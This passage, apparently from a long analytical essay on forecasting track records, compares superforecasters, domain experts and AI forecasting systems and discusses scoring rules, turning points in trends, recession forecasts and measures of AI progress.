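| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to miss all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent.

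Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

The experts expected faster change in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. The near-tie between the groups may partly reflect errors that cancelled out, and a different mix of AI and climate technology questions among the 38 might have put either group ahead.

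### Why the missing correlation is hard to interpret

The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. For every risk it examined, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

A lack of correlation between people's accuracy on ordinary questions and their forecasts for 2100 doesn't mean that skill fails to carry over. It compares accuracy with opinion, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 10%. The best forecasters all say 10%, while half of the worst say 1% and the other half say 19%. Skill carries over perfectly in this example, but both groups have the same average forecast, so accuracy and belief are uncorrelated. It would be more informative to check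 whether the most accurate people agree with one another more closely than the least accurate do, although the most accurate could also agree on something false.

A strong correlation would also have been ambiguous. Many of the resolved questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, so people who habitually give low probabilities would tend to score well, and they would also tend to give low probabilities of catastrophe. Accuracy would then correlate with optimism even if nobody had any insight into the next 75 years.

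The narrow spread of skill makes the null result weaker still. The organisers recruited only superforecasters and experts, and it is hard to detect the effects of skill among people who all have a similar amount of it. If r is the correlation between skill and belief in a broad population, and the spread of skill in the tournament is a fraction u of the spread in that population, then the usual correction gives an expected correlation of

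ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 1/3, the expected correlation is 0.19. Luck also has a large effect on scores from only 38 questions, and if it accounts for half of the variation in scores, the expected correlation falls to 0.13. A study of 169 people would then find a statistically significant result only about four times in ten. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that even a fairly strong link could easily have gone undetected.

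The 0.18 standard deviation difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts is far too small to justify trusting either group's view of extinction over the other's, so no one can defend superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk by citing superior accuracy in this tournament. The experts' better forecasts of AI test scores are some evidence that they understood the pace of progress, but forecasting that AI systems will be capable is different from forecasting that they will cause a catastrophe.

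More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. Unless several such unlikely events occur, the 2030 results may not distinguish between the groups much better than the first 38 questions did.

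### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 provide a direct test at long range. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast border changes and secessions. The last of these questions could not be resolved until 2022.

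| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 42 | 40 |
| Share with a change within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-specialists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear proliferation clearly did better than non-specialists. On forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, they also beat, by wide margins, the rules of always predicting no change and of always predicting the actual rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on border disputes had no such advantage over non-specialists. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones.

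These results are moderately encouraging about whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. On the topic where specialists had an advantage at short range, accuracy held up better at long range. But this compares only two topics, and the nuclear result depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that changed status. Pakistan and North Korea counted twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The two surveys together also included only 15 self-identified nuclear specialists.

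The study provides almost no evidence about whether accuracy carries over to small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues chose kinds of change that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and were told to round down to zero if they thought an event was closer to impossible than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and a zero could have meant a probability of one in a million or one in twenty-five.

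Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single rare event could therefore have overturned the study's main finding about expertise without any change in the forecasts.

### Two camps and a 170-fold gap

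The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to connect near-term questions to a long-run dispute. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would move their estimates the most.

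People with coherent beliefs can't predict which way new evidence will move their estimate on average, because if they could, they should already have moved it. For a sceptic at 0.12%, the average of all possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood, must also be 0.12%, so the chance of ever reaching 20% is at most 0.12/20 = 0.6%. Sceptics who said that some fairly likely event by 2030 would bring them to 20% would be contradicting their own forecast.

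Sceptics will therefore come close to the concerned group's estimate after near-term questions resolve only if something happens that the sceptics now consider very unlikely. The concerned group could change its estimate substantially without such a surprise. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could consistently expect an 80% chance of eventually lowering that estimate almost to zero. But a few quiet years before 2030 would be weak evidence about the rest of the century, particularly for someone who expects the danger to come from more advanced systems.

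Superforecasters' records would help settle the dispute if they showed that superforecasters can tell a 0.12% risk from a 20% one without a long history to consult. But their tournament records come from questions with much more moderate odds. The institute's account of the 2022 tournament lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

### AI systems reach parity

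The same problem now applies to AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

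The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several language models make forecasts, which another model turns into a final probability. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Seventeen entries also ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results on data questions. The institute says the evidence is more consistent with parity than with AI superiority because the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially.

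The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for the comparison in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but teamwork and frequent updating were important parts of the method that won the IARPA tournaments.

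The forecasting site Metaculus recruits human opponents for each contest in its FutureEval series. Ten "Pros", whom it selects for their past accuracy and clear reasoning, face a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots score

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

and other types of question work similarly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages for each contest. The last column below converts them into the typical amount by which the Pros' probability for the actual outcome exceeded the bots'.

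| Contest | Bots' average score | Pros' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring contest, where the two teams had 99 questions in common. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Individual Pros still did better than most bots. In the summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

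*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer Metaculus Cup, an open competition. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests. Together with the FutureEval results, though, they are strong evidence that the best AI systems are about as accurate as top humans on short-range questions.

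### Forecasts copied from the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price on its market questions, so a system could score respectably by repeating that price or staying close to it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much a copier would earn. ForecastBench starts with a forecaster's Brier score on each question and subtracts the score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. It then converts the average difference, D, into an index:

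index = 100 × (1 − √(D + C))

Here C is the average Brier score of the market prices, about 0.077 in August 2026. A higher index is better. Anyone who submitted the displayed price, which was ten days older, would score about 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

Copying alone therefore can't explain Cassi's result, but it could explain many others. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a copier would. ForecastBench ran its own basic models with and without the price. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely above the 50 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%.

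Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market when each was tested alone. Dominus considers those two tests fair because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. However, the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions, and they also saw the market prices.

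Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market's accuracy but also relied heavily on market-based measures. Copying the market works well for interest rates because thousands of people trade on them. It helps much less with a new kind of catastrophe, for which there may be no market, or only one with unreliable prices.

### If one thing happens, will another?

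A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the questions.

Newer systems may have improved a lot since then. The researchers Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual progress and thought the current systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, and they were working on a benchmark to test it. The older result is still evidence that skill at ordinary questions doesn't automatically carry over, even to questions about the same subjects and period.

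Estimates of catastrophic risk rely heavily on conditional forecasts. Someone might multiply the chance that a dangerous technology appears, the chance that somebody misuses it if it appears, and the chance that defences fail if somebody does. If each estimate is 50% too high, the product is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the correct value. A forecaster with an excellent record on questions like the first can still get the other two badly wrong.

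Policymakers usually want to know the effects of their own actions, which are harder to forecast. Karger and colleagues give the example of a carbon tax that governments would adopt only after Florida was under water. A conditional forecast would correctly link the tax with terrible flooding, even if the tax reduced the damage. To find out whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This gives them many outcomes, but skill in the game would still have to carry over to the real world.

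### Questions the contests don't ask

The contests in which AI systems have reached parity cover a narrow part of what matters for extreme risks. All questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved between January and May 2026, and two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for most such questions, but following it would improve a bot's score without improving its judgment about the exceptions.

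On Metaculus, 27 of the 99 shared questions asked for a probability distribution over a quantity, such as the price of petrol or the number of cars Tesla would deliver, rather than a yes-or-no answer. But the site rejects distributions that put almost no probability within the range it has set. This rule prevents absurdly low scores from typing errors and confused models. As Metaculus acknowledges, it also spares bots the penalty for their worst numeric forecasts, which are the errors that would matter most for a fat-tailed quantity. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, although the institute planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026.

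None of these contests scores estimates of how many people a disaster would kill, forecasts for the second half of the century, or probabilities for unprecedented events. Superforecasters' judgment about such things remains untested, so matching their scores doesn't show that an AI system can judge them well. Equal scores also don't imply equal judgment in the tail, as Wessel and colleagues found with their wind forecasts.

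AI forecasters have an advantage over people as research subjects because they can answer far more questions. Some ForecastBench entries have made forecasts on about 3,000 market questions that have since resolved. In about half of the benchmark's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Among 1,500 such questions, about 30 upsets would occur if the unlikely outcome had an average chance of 2%, compared with seven or eight if the average were 0.5%. Researchers could use a sample of that size to check whether a system's small probabilities are roughly right, at least for familiar kinds of events.

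## Turning points and what a record of steady trends shows about them

Even a large sample of familiar events can't show how a forecaster will do when the process behind the events changes. A turning point, when a quantity leaves its previous trend, can take three forms. If the trend is a straight line,

level = a + b × years

then a jump changes a, a change of slope makes b larger or smaller, and a reversal changes the sign of b.

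The table shows how far off two simple forecasters would be in the three years after a break in the trend of an index that had risen 5 points a year. One keeps extending the old line, while the other adds 5 to the latest reading each year.

| Break | What the index does | Errors from extending the old line | Errors from starting again each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Gains an extra 20 points at once, then rises 5 a year | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 0, 0 |
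| Change of slope | Rises 10 a year | 5, 10, 15 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Reversal | Falls 5 a year | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 10, 10 |

Forecasters who look at the latest reading recover from a jump after one year of bad forecasts. After a change of slope or a reversal, they also have to notice that the rate has changed, which is rarely clear from one odd reading.

A turning point is different from a tail event. If a river's yearly high-water mark has followed the same distribution for centuries, a once-in-500-years flood is a tail event but not a turning point, because the odds for next year are unchanged. Suppose instead that a country's unemployment rate falls from 7% to 5% over four years and then starts to rise by half a point a year. This is a turning point even though every reading is ordinary, and a forecast that extends the earlier decline will be wrong by more each year. Someone who knows the flood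 distribution perfectly could still miss the turn in unemployment. Some events, such as the 2008 financial crisis, are both tail events and turning points.

### Calm years as evidence

To compare forecasters A and B on the same questions, take the ratio

(A's probability for what happened) / (B's probability for what happened)

for each question and multiply the ratios together. The product measures how strongly the outcomes favour A, and its logarithm is the difference between their total log scores.

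If A and B give the same probabilities for as long as the trend holds, every ratio is 1, and so is their product, however many questions they answer. A may understand what drives the trend while B only extrapolates it, but we can't tell them apart from the record. B's method is even a reasonable one in calm times, since simple extrapolation did about as well as the median forecast in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

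The record can also favour the worse forecaster. Suppose the true chance of a break is 10% each year, and A puts it at 10% and B at 1%. A calm year favours B by 1.1 to 1, because B gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and A gave it 0.90. Five calm years favour B by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 to 1. If the break comes in the sixth year, that year favours A by 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1, and the whole record then favours A by 10/1.6, or about 6 to 1.

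If the chance of a break is 10% each year, 59% of five-year periods will be calm throughout. An organiser who ran many separate five-year contests would therefore rank B above A in most of them, even though A is the better forecaster. About 24 calm years would provide as much evidence for B as a single break provides for A.

These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The chance of a break is the same every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next.
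- Both forecasters state what they believe and don't change their minds.
- Organisers ask about the break directly and can agree on whether it has happened.
- Either A or B is right, and before the contest nobody had a reason to favour one of them.

The last assumption matters when people use the result. Someone who began by thinking B ten times as likely to be right would still lean slightly towards B after the break.

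A forecaster's belief about breaks affects their answers even though most tournaments don't ask about breaks directly. Suppose the index has a 95% chance of passing some level next year if the trend holds and a 20% chance if it breaks. A, who sees a 10% chance of a break, should say 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%. B, who thinks a break is less likely, should say about 94%. If the trend holds and the index passes the level, A scores worse than B because A gave more weight to a break. A forecaster who wants to look good over the next year or two therefore does best to ignore breaks.

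Constant probabilities also don't show when a break is more likely, which is what most users of forecasts want to know. A third forecaster, C, might say 2% in each of the five calm years and 50% in the sixth. The outcomes are nearly 8 times as likely under C's forecasts as under A's. If some years really are more dangerous than others, and C can repeatedly identify them in advance, C has a skill that A lacks. Researchers need a field with many breaks to find out whether anyone has this skill.

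### Recessions

Economics is a good field for studying turning points because growth and recession alternate and economists publish forecasts for dozens of countries. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession whenever a country's real GDP fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. For each case, they checked whether the average private-sector forecast was for GDP to fall.

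| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly, predicting 6 of the 153 recessions in the first April. The five that private-sector economists predicted that early were all among the 83 recessions between 2008 and 2014. They had missed all 70 before that. In January 2008 the average forecast for US growth in 2009 was about 3%, and forecasters lowered it step by step over the next two years to roughly the actual figure of −3%.

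The figure of 5 out of 153 shows that economists could rarely tell a year ahead which years would be bad, but it doesn't show that they thought a recession was nearly impossible. They were forecasting growth, not the probability of recession. An average forecast below zero means, roughly, that economists thought a recession more likely than not. Someone who correctly saw a 40% chance of recession would still have forecast positive growth, and would count as having missed the recession if one followed. Since recessions occur in only 12% of cases, an economist with no special information should never forecast one.

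Predicting recessions more readily wouldn't have solved the problem. In the signal detection model that Tetlock and colleagues use, d′ measures how well forecasters tell recession years from other years. The first April's hits and false alarms correspond to a d′ of about 0.6. At that skill level, economists could have caught half of the recessions only by raising false alarms in about 27% of the other years, or roughly 300 times. A year later, d′ had risen to about 2.1, but many of the recessions had already started.

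The 153 cases also amount to fewer than 153 independent turning points. By a count from An and colleagues' list, 47 of them followed a year in which GDP had already fallen. Greece's GDP, for example, fell every year from 2009 to 2013. These 47 cases continued a downturn, so at most 106 began one. Forty of the 153 were in 2009, when one financial crisis pulled down economies across the world, and a single misjudgment could explain most of those misses.

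An and colleagues also found that economists overestimated growth in recession years by 5.9 percentage points in the first April and still by 2.0 points a year later. Part of this error reflects the forecaster's dilemma, because the figures cover only the years that turned out badly. Economists lowered their forecasts during the year before 134 of the 153 recessions, but this doesn't necessarily show that they saw the recessions coming. The average forecast for all years also drifted down over those months, and An and colleagues don't report how often economists made such cuts before years of growth.

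There are several possible explanations for why economists fail to predict recessions. They may lack the information, because data arrive late and recessions can follow political shocks that nobody foresees. They may lack the incentive, if a false alarm hurts their reputation more than a correct warning helps it. Or they may take in bad news too slowly. Economists also missed booms, which suggests a lack of information, since they have little reason to fear the embarrassment of predicting good times. In years when growth was unusually high, their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December.

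### Has anyone been early again and again?

An and colleagues didn't examine individual forecasters, so their average could hide a few who saw the recessions coming. The IMF doesn't seem to be one of them. The economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

A few successful calls prove little about an individual forecaster. If 200 economists each predicted a recession at random in one year out of four, about three of them would correctly call three recessions in a row. Newspapers would interview those three, but each would also have raised about five false alarms in every 20 years of growth, so anyone assessing them needs the full list of their predictions.

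Scoring rules can weigh hits against false alarms. In *Scoring the Leading Indicators* (1989), Diebold and Rudebusch used them to score the probabilities of a turning point they calculated from the US index of leading indicators. This index combines series that tend to move before the rest of the economy, such as share prices, new orders and building contracts.

Their method updates a probability each month, as Filardo (2004), in *The 2001 US recession*, explains. Let P be last month's probability that the index has turned down, and let R be how many times more likely this month's reading is in a downturn than in an expansion. With a 2% chance of a downturn starting in any month, the new odds are

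R × [P + 0.02(1 − P)] / [0.98(1 − P)]

Starting from P = 0, five weak monthly readings in a row with R = 4 raise the probability to 8%, 29%, 64%, 88% and 97%. Diebold and Rudebusch signal a turning point at 95%, so the signal here comes in the fifth month. A threshold of 50% would give the signal two months earlier but produce more false alarms.

A forecaster can have skill, as measured by a Brier score calculated over every month, even if most of their alarms are false. Suppose five recessions begin over 240 months. A forecaster who says 0% every month collects a total penalty of 5. Another, who says 30% just before each recession and 1% in ordinary months, collects about 2.5. Each false alarm at 30% adds 0.09, so the second forecaster could raise 28 of them over the 20 years and still have a lower total penalty than the first.

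The leading index may have such skill, but its record is mixed. Anderson and Erceg (1989), in *Forecasting turning points with leading indicators*, conclude that it provides useful information about peaks and troughs but tends to give false signals. Filardo took four kinds of model from an article published in 1999, tested them on the 2001 US recession, and found that the ones using the leading index did particularly well, even with the data available at the time.

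Stock and Watson (2003), in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?*, found that share prices, interest-rate spreads and unemployment claims pointed to slower growth, but none predicted how sharp the slowdown would be. Housing starts, orders for new capital equipment and consumer sentiment, all previously reliable, gave no early warning. A combination of indicators did somewhat better than a simple model that extrapolates from past growth.

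These findings can both be right, because Filardo tested whether models signalled a recession, while Stock and Watson tested how well indicators predicted growth. Together they suggest that the index can sometimes signal a turn but gives little information about the size of the fall. One more success in 2001 is also weak evidence that the index is reliable, particularly because some components that had worked before failed that time.

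### Do good habits carry over?

Someone who trusts track records could reasonably reply to the likelihood argument that calm-period questions measure both how well forecasters extend a trend and whether they have habits that ought to help when the trend breaks. These habits are giving realistic ranges, updating quickly, and reasoning from causes instead of extending curves. The evidence that each habit helps is weaker than one might hope.

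Suppose the index that rises 5 points a year varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 2. A forecaster who ignores breaks gives a 90% range of 1.7 to 8.3 for next year's change. Another, who believes there is a 10% chance of a reversal to −5, gives a range of −5 to 8.2. In calm years the narrow range contains 90% of outcomes, as it should, and the wide one contains 94%, so a calibration check in those years slightly favours the forecaster who ignores breaks.

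Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models on this kind of problem. They gave up to 30 models the history of a fast-growing quantity and asked for five percentiles of its future value, from the 10th to the 90th. They used rank correlation to compare the models' accuracy with their general ability, measured by a combined score on standard benchmarks. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

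One of Merrill and colleagues' datasets covers measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. Each of its 1,339 series starts with 12 weeks of rising cases in one state. The correlation between ability and accuracy was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead, by which time most outbreaks had peaked and declined. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention made cases crash, the correlation was −0.62. When they replaced the exponential growth with linear growth and kept the crash, it rose to +0.61.

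The more capable models recognised exponential growth and extrapolated it more aggressively. They raised their 90th percentile along with the curve but kept their 10th percentile close to that of weaker models. Their ranges were therefore wide in the direction of more growth, which does not help when the trend reverses.

The problem didn't show up on yes-or-no questions. In a strategy game that Merrill and colleagues also used, the correlation for full distributions fell from +0.67 for the nearest forecasts to −0.42 for the furthest. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, it was +0.45. They got a similar result when they converted the models' distributions into yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold, so the difference came from the scoring, not from how they asked the questions.

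The finding has limits. Merrill and colleagues chose their data on house prices, hyperinflation and Covid-19 because they knew the trend had broken, which again risks the forecaster's dilemma. They didn't select the measles seasons this way, but the 95% interval for that long-range correlation runs from −0.69 to −0.03, so the true effect could be small. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such reversal. The most capable model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better. They also didn't test people. Still, this is direct evidence that the best forecasters during a trend can be the worst after it ends.

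**Quick updating.** Karger and colleagues put their hope in quick updaters, but a simple model shows why a calm record may hide this virtue. A forecaster tracks some level by moving a fraction w of the way from the old estimate to each new reading. If the level jumps by 10, the error after three readings is

10(1 − w)³

which is 5.1 for a slow updater with w = 0.2 and 0.6 for a quick one with w = 0.6. While the level is steady, however, the new readings contain only noise. If the noise has variance s², the average squared forecasting error is

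2s² / (2 − w)

or 1.11s² for the slow updater and 1.43s² for the quick one. The slow updater therefore has the better record until the jump, and much the worse one just after it. Quick updating can also backfire before a break, as it did on the IARPA question about a deadly clash in the China seas.

An and colleagues found that in years without a recession, a one-point revision to the private-sector forecast was typically followed by another 0.35 points in the same direction. If economists used new information fully, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one, so this pattern suggests that they were taking in news too slowly. In recession years the figure was only about 0.09, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Economists' slowness in calm years was thus a poor guide to how they behaved in a downturn. They responded faster in recessions than their calm-year record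 suggested, but this still didn't give them much warning.

Someone who knows that epidemics run out of people to infect, or that governments eventually reform a collapsing currency, shouldn't expect exponential growth to continue forever. Merrill and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps the models by telling them what the numbers represented. For Covid-19, naming the country and the start date changed the correlation between ability and accuracy from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, adding context made no difference.

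The Covid-19 result may reflect the models' memory of how the pandemic went in that country rather than causal knowledge. The measles test is less likely to have this problem, because Merrill and colleagues told the models only that the series showed a communicable disease, without naming the disease, the state or the year. With that information, the correlation at 20 weeks moved from −0.50 to −0.08. Knowing the kind of process seems to have removed most of the more capable models' disadvantage at that range, but it didn't restore their usual lead.

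A model can have relevant knowledge and fail to use it in a forecast. When Merrill and colleagues asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, models correctly identified the crisis 46 times out of 48. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

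*Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* compares AI forecasters and reports that the better one differed mainly in looking for its own blind spots in advance and considering highly improbable events. This is more encouraging, but it links the habit to accuracy in general, not to accuracy at turning points. The recession indicators also show the limits of causal reasoning, because causes can change. Housing starts had a plausible role in earlier recessions, but the housing market stayed healthy in 2001.

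### Tests aimed at breaks

If calm records are such a weak guide, researchers could test forecasters on breaks directly.

Researchers could test AI forecasters on past turning points. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, has a benchmark of 1,907 questions that have already resolved, of which 392 ask for a number and the rest for yes or no. For each question, an AI system starts at a simulated date in the past and searches a frozen collection of web pages that FutureSearch gathered before the answer was known. The same method could start a system just before a market crash or an epidemic's peak, and it gives results immediately because the outcomes are already known.

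The main weakness of replays is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. Freezing the web pages doesn't remove what a model learned in training. A current model was trained on a great deal of text about the 2008 crisis, and telling it to imagine that it is 2007 won't erase that. Developers could train a model only on text from before 2008, but they would have much less text, and they would be testing that model instead of the one people want to use. Replays of events since a current model's training ended avoid the problem, but they may include few turning points.

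Leakage also affects replays that don't involve AI. Statistical agencies revise their figures for months or years, so a recession that is obvious in today's data may not have been visible in the data economists had at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch addressed this problem in *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index* by judging the index on its figures as first published. A replay must also include calm periods in realistic proportion, or it will recreate the forecaster's dilemma.

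Early-warning questions are about events that should happen before a break in a trend, such as a fall in orders for new equipment before a recession. Nobody can know the answers in advance because the events are in the future. Conditional trees extend the idea to later and larger events, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a case study of the method on AI risk in 2024.

These questions resolve sooner, but they may test the wrong thing. Suppose A and B agree that orders have a 20% chance of falling each year, but A thinks a recession follows such a fall 30% of the time and B thinks 3%. Their scores on forecasts of orders will be identical, however many they make, because they disagree only about the link between orders and recessions. That link can be tested only when orders fall, about once in five years. If no recession follows, the evidence favours B by only 1.4 to 1 (0.97/0.70).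 A sign that came before earlier breaks may also fail to come before the next one, as happened with previously reliable indicators in 2001.

Simulated worlds avoid the shortage of breaks. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes Freeciv, the strategy game behind Merrill and colleagues' results. Computer players run rival civilizations, and after 60 turns the researchers freeze the game and write a report on the state of the world. Forecasters read the report and predict what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. The first version has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, from 11 simulated worlds.

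Breaks are common in these games. Merrill and colleagues report that in 91% of the worlds, a civilization's treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak. Models badly underestimated the risk of low outcomes. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes were below the level that models had given only a 10% chance of falling below. A forecaster who seemed well calibrated on the first few turns could have proved badly calibrated within minutes.

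Lee and colleagues also tried causal questions by changing a saved game, either switching a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They had only these two changes and describe them as demonstrations. Alexander argues that the game can still provide preliminary evidence, since there is no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting should differ between Freeciv and the real world.

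Lee and colleagues propose a further step that would help most with the likelihood problem. They would run the same starting position many times with different random events, then score forecasts against how often something happened instead of whether it happened once. In 200 runs, a break with a 10% chance would occur about 20 times and one with a 1% chance about twice. A single question would then separate a forecaster who said 10% from one who said 1%, without years of waiting. They had not done this at the time of their paper.

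The obvious weakness is that Freeciv is a game with fixed rules and players that follow simple programs, and every war or collapse in it comes from something its designers put in. A real turning point may come from a cause nobody has thought of. There is also no useful human comparison yet. In a pilot study, ten people tried 24 of the questions about quantities, and their combined forecasts were about as good as spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers.

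Lee and colleagues have some evidence that skill in the game is related to skill outside it. Across 30 models, scores on the game's yes-or-no questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's questions about real data series. The correlation is moderate, but it covers only yes-or-no questions, which didn't reveal the more capable models' failure at breaks.

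## Forecasts of AI progress before and after the pace changed

The pace of AI progress has changed far less often than the business cycle has turned, but people with very different track records made forecasts before and after those changes. The pace rose in 2024 and may have risen again in 2026. To judge the forecasts, it helps to know what kind of change each was and how much of it might come from how researchers measure progress.

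### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the "time horizon" calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which is how long a software task takes people if an AI system completes such tasks half the time
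- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI, a research group, compared the curves by fitting each one to the data up to a given date and checking how well it predicted the next six months. The group then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

A pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models and one for the rest, performed best on the first three measures. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, largely by rewarding them for correct answers (reinforcement learning). These models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

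This is strong evidence that progress did not follow a single straight line, but weaker evidence about which curve it did follow, because several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well. Epoch AI also chose its curves after reasoning models had arrived, so a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Developers may not have trained their models for such restricted conditions, or one year of data from before the break may be too little to reveal a change. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

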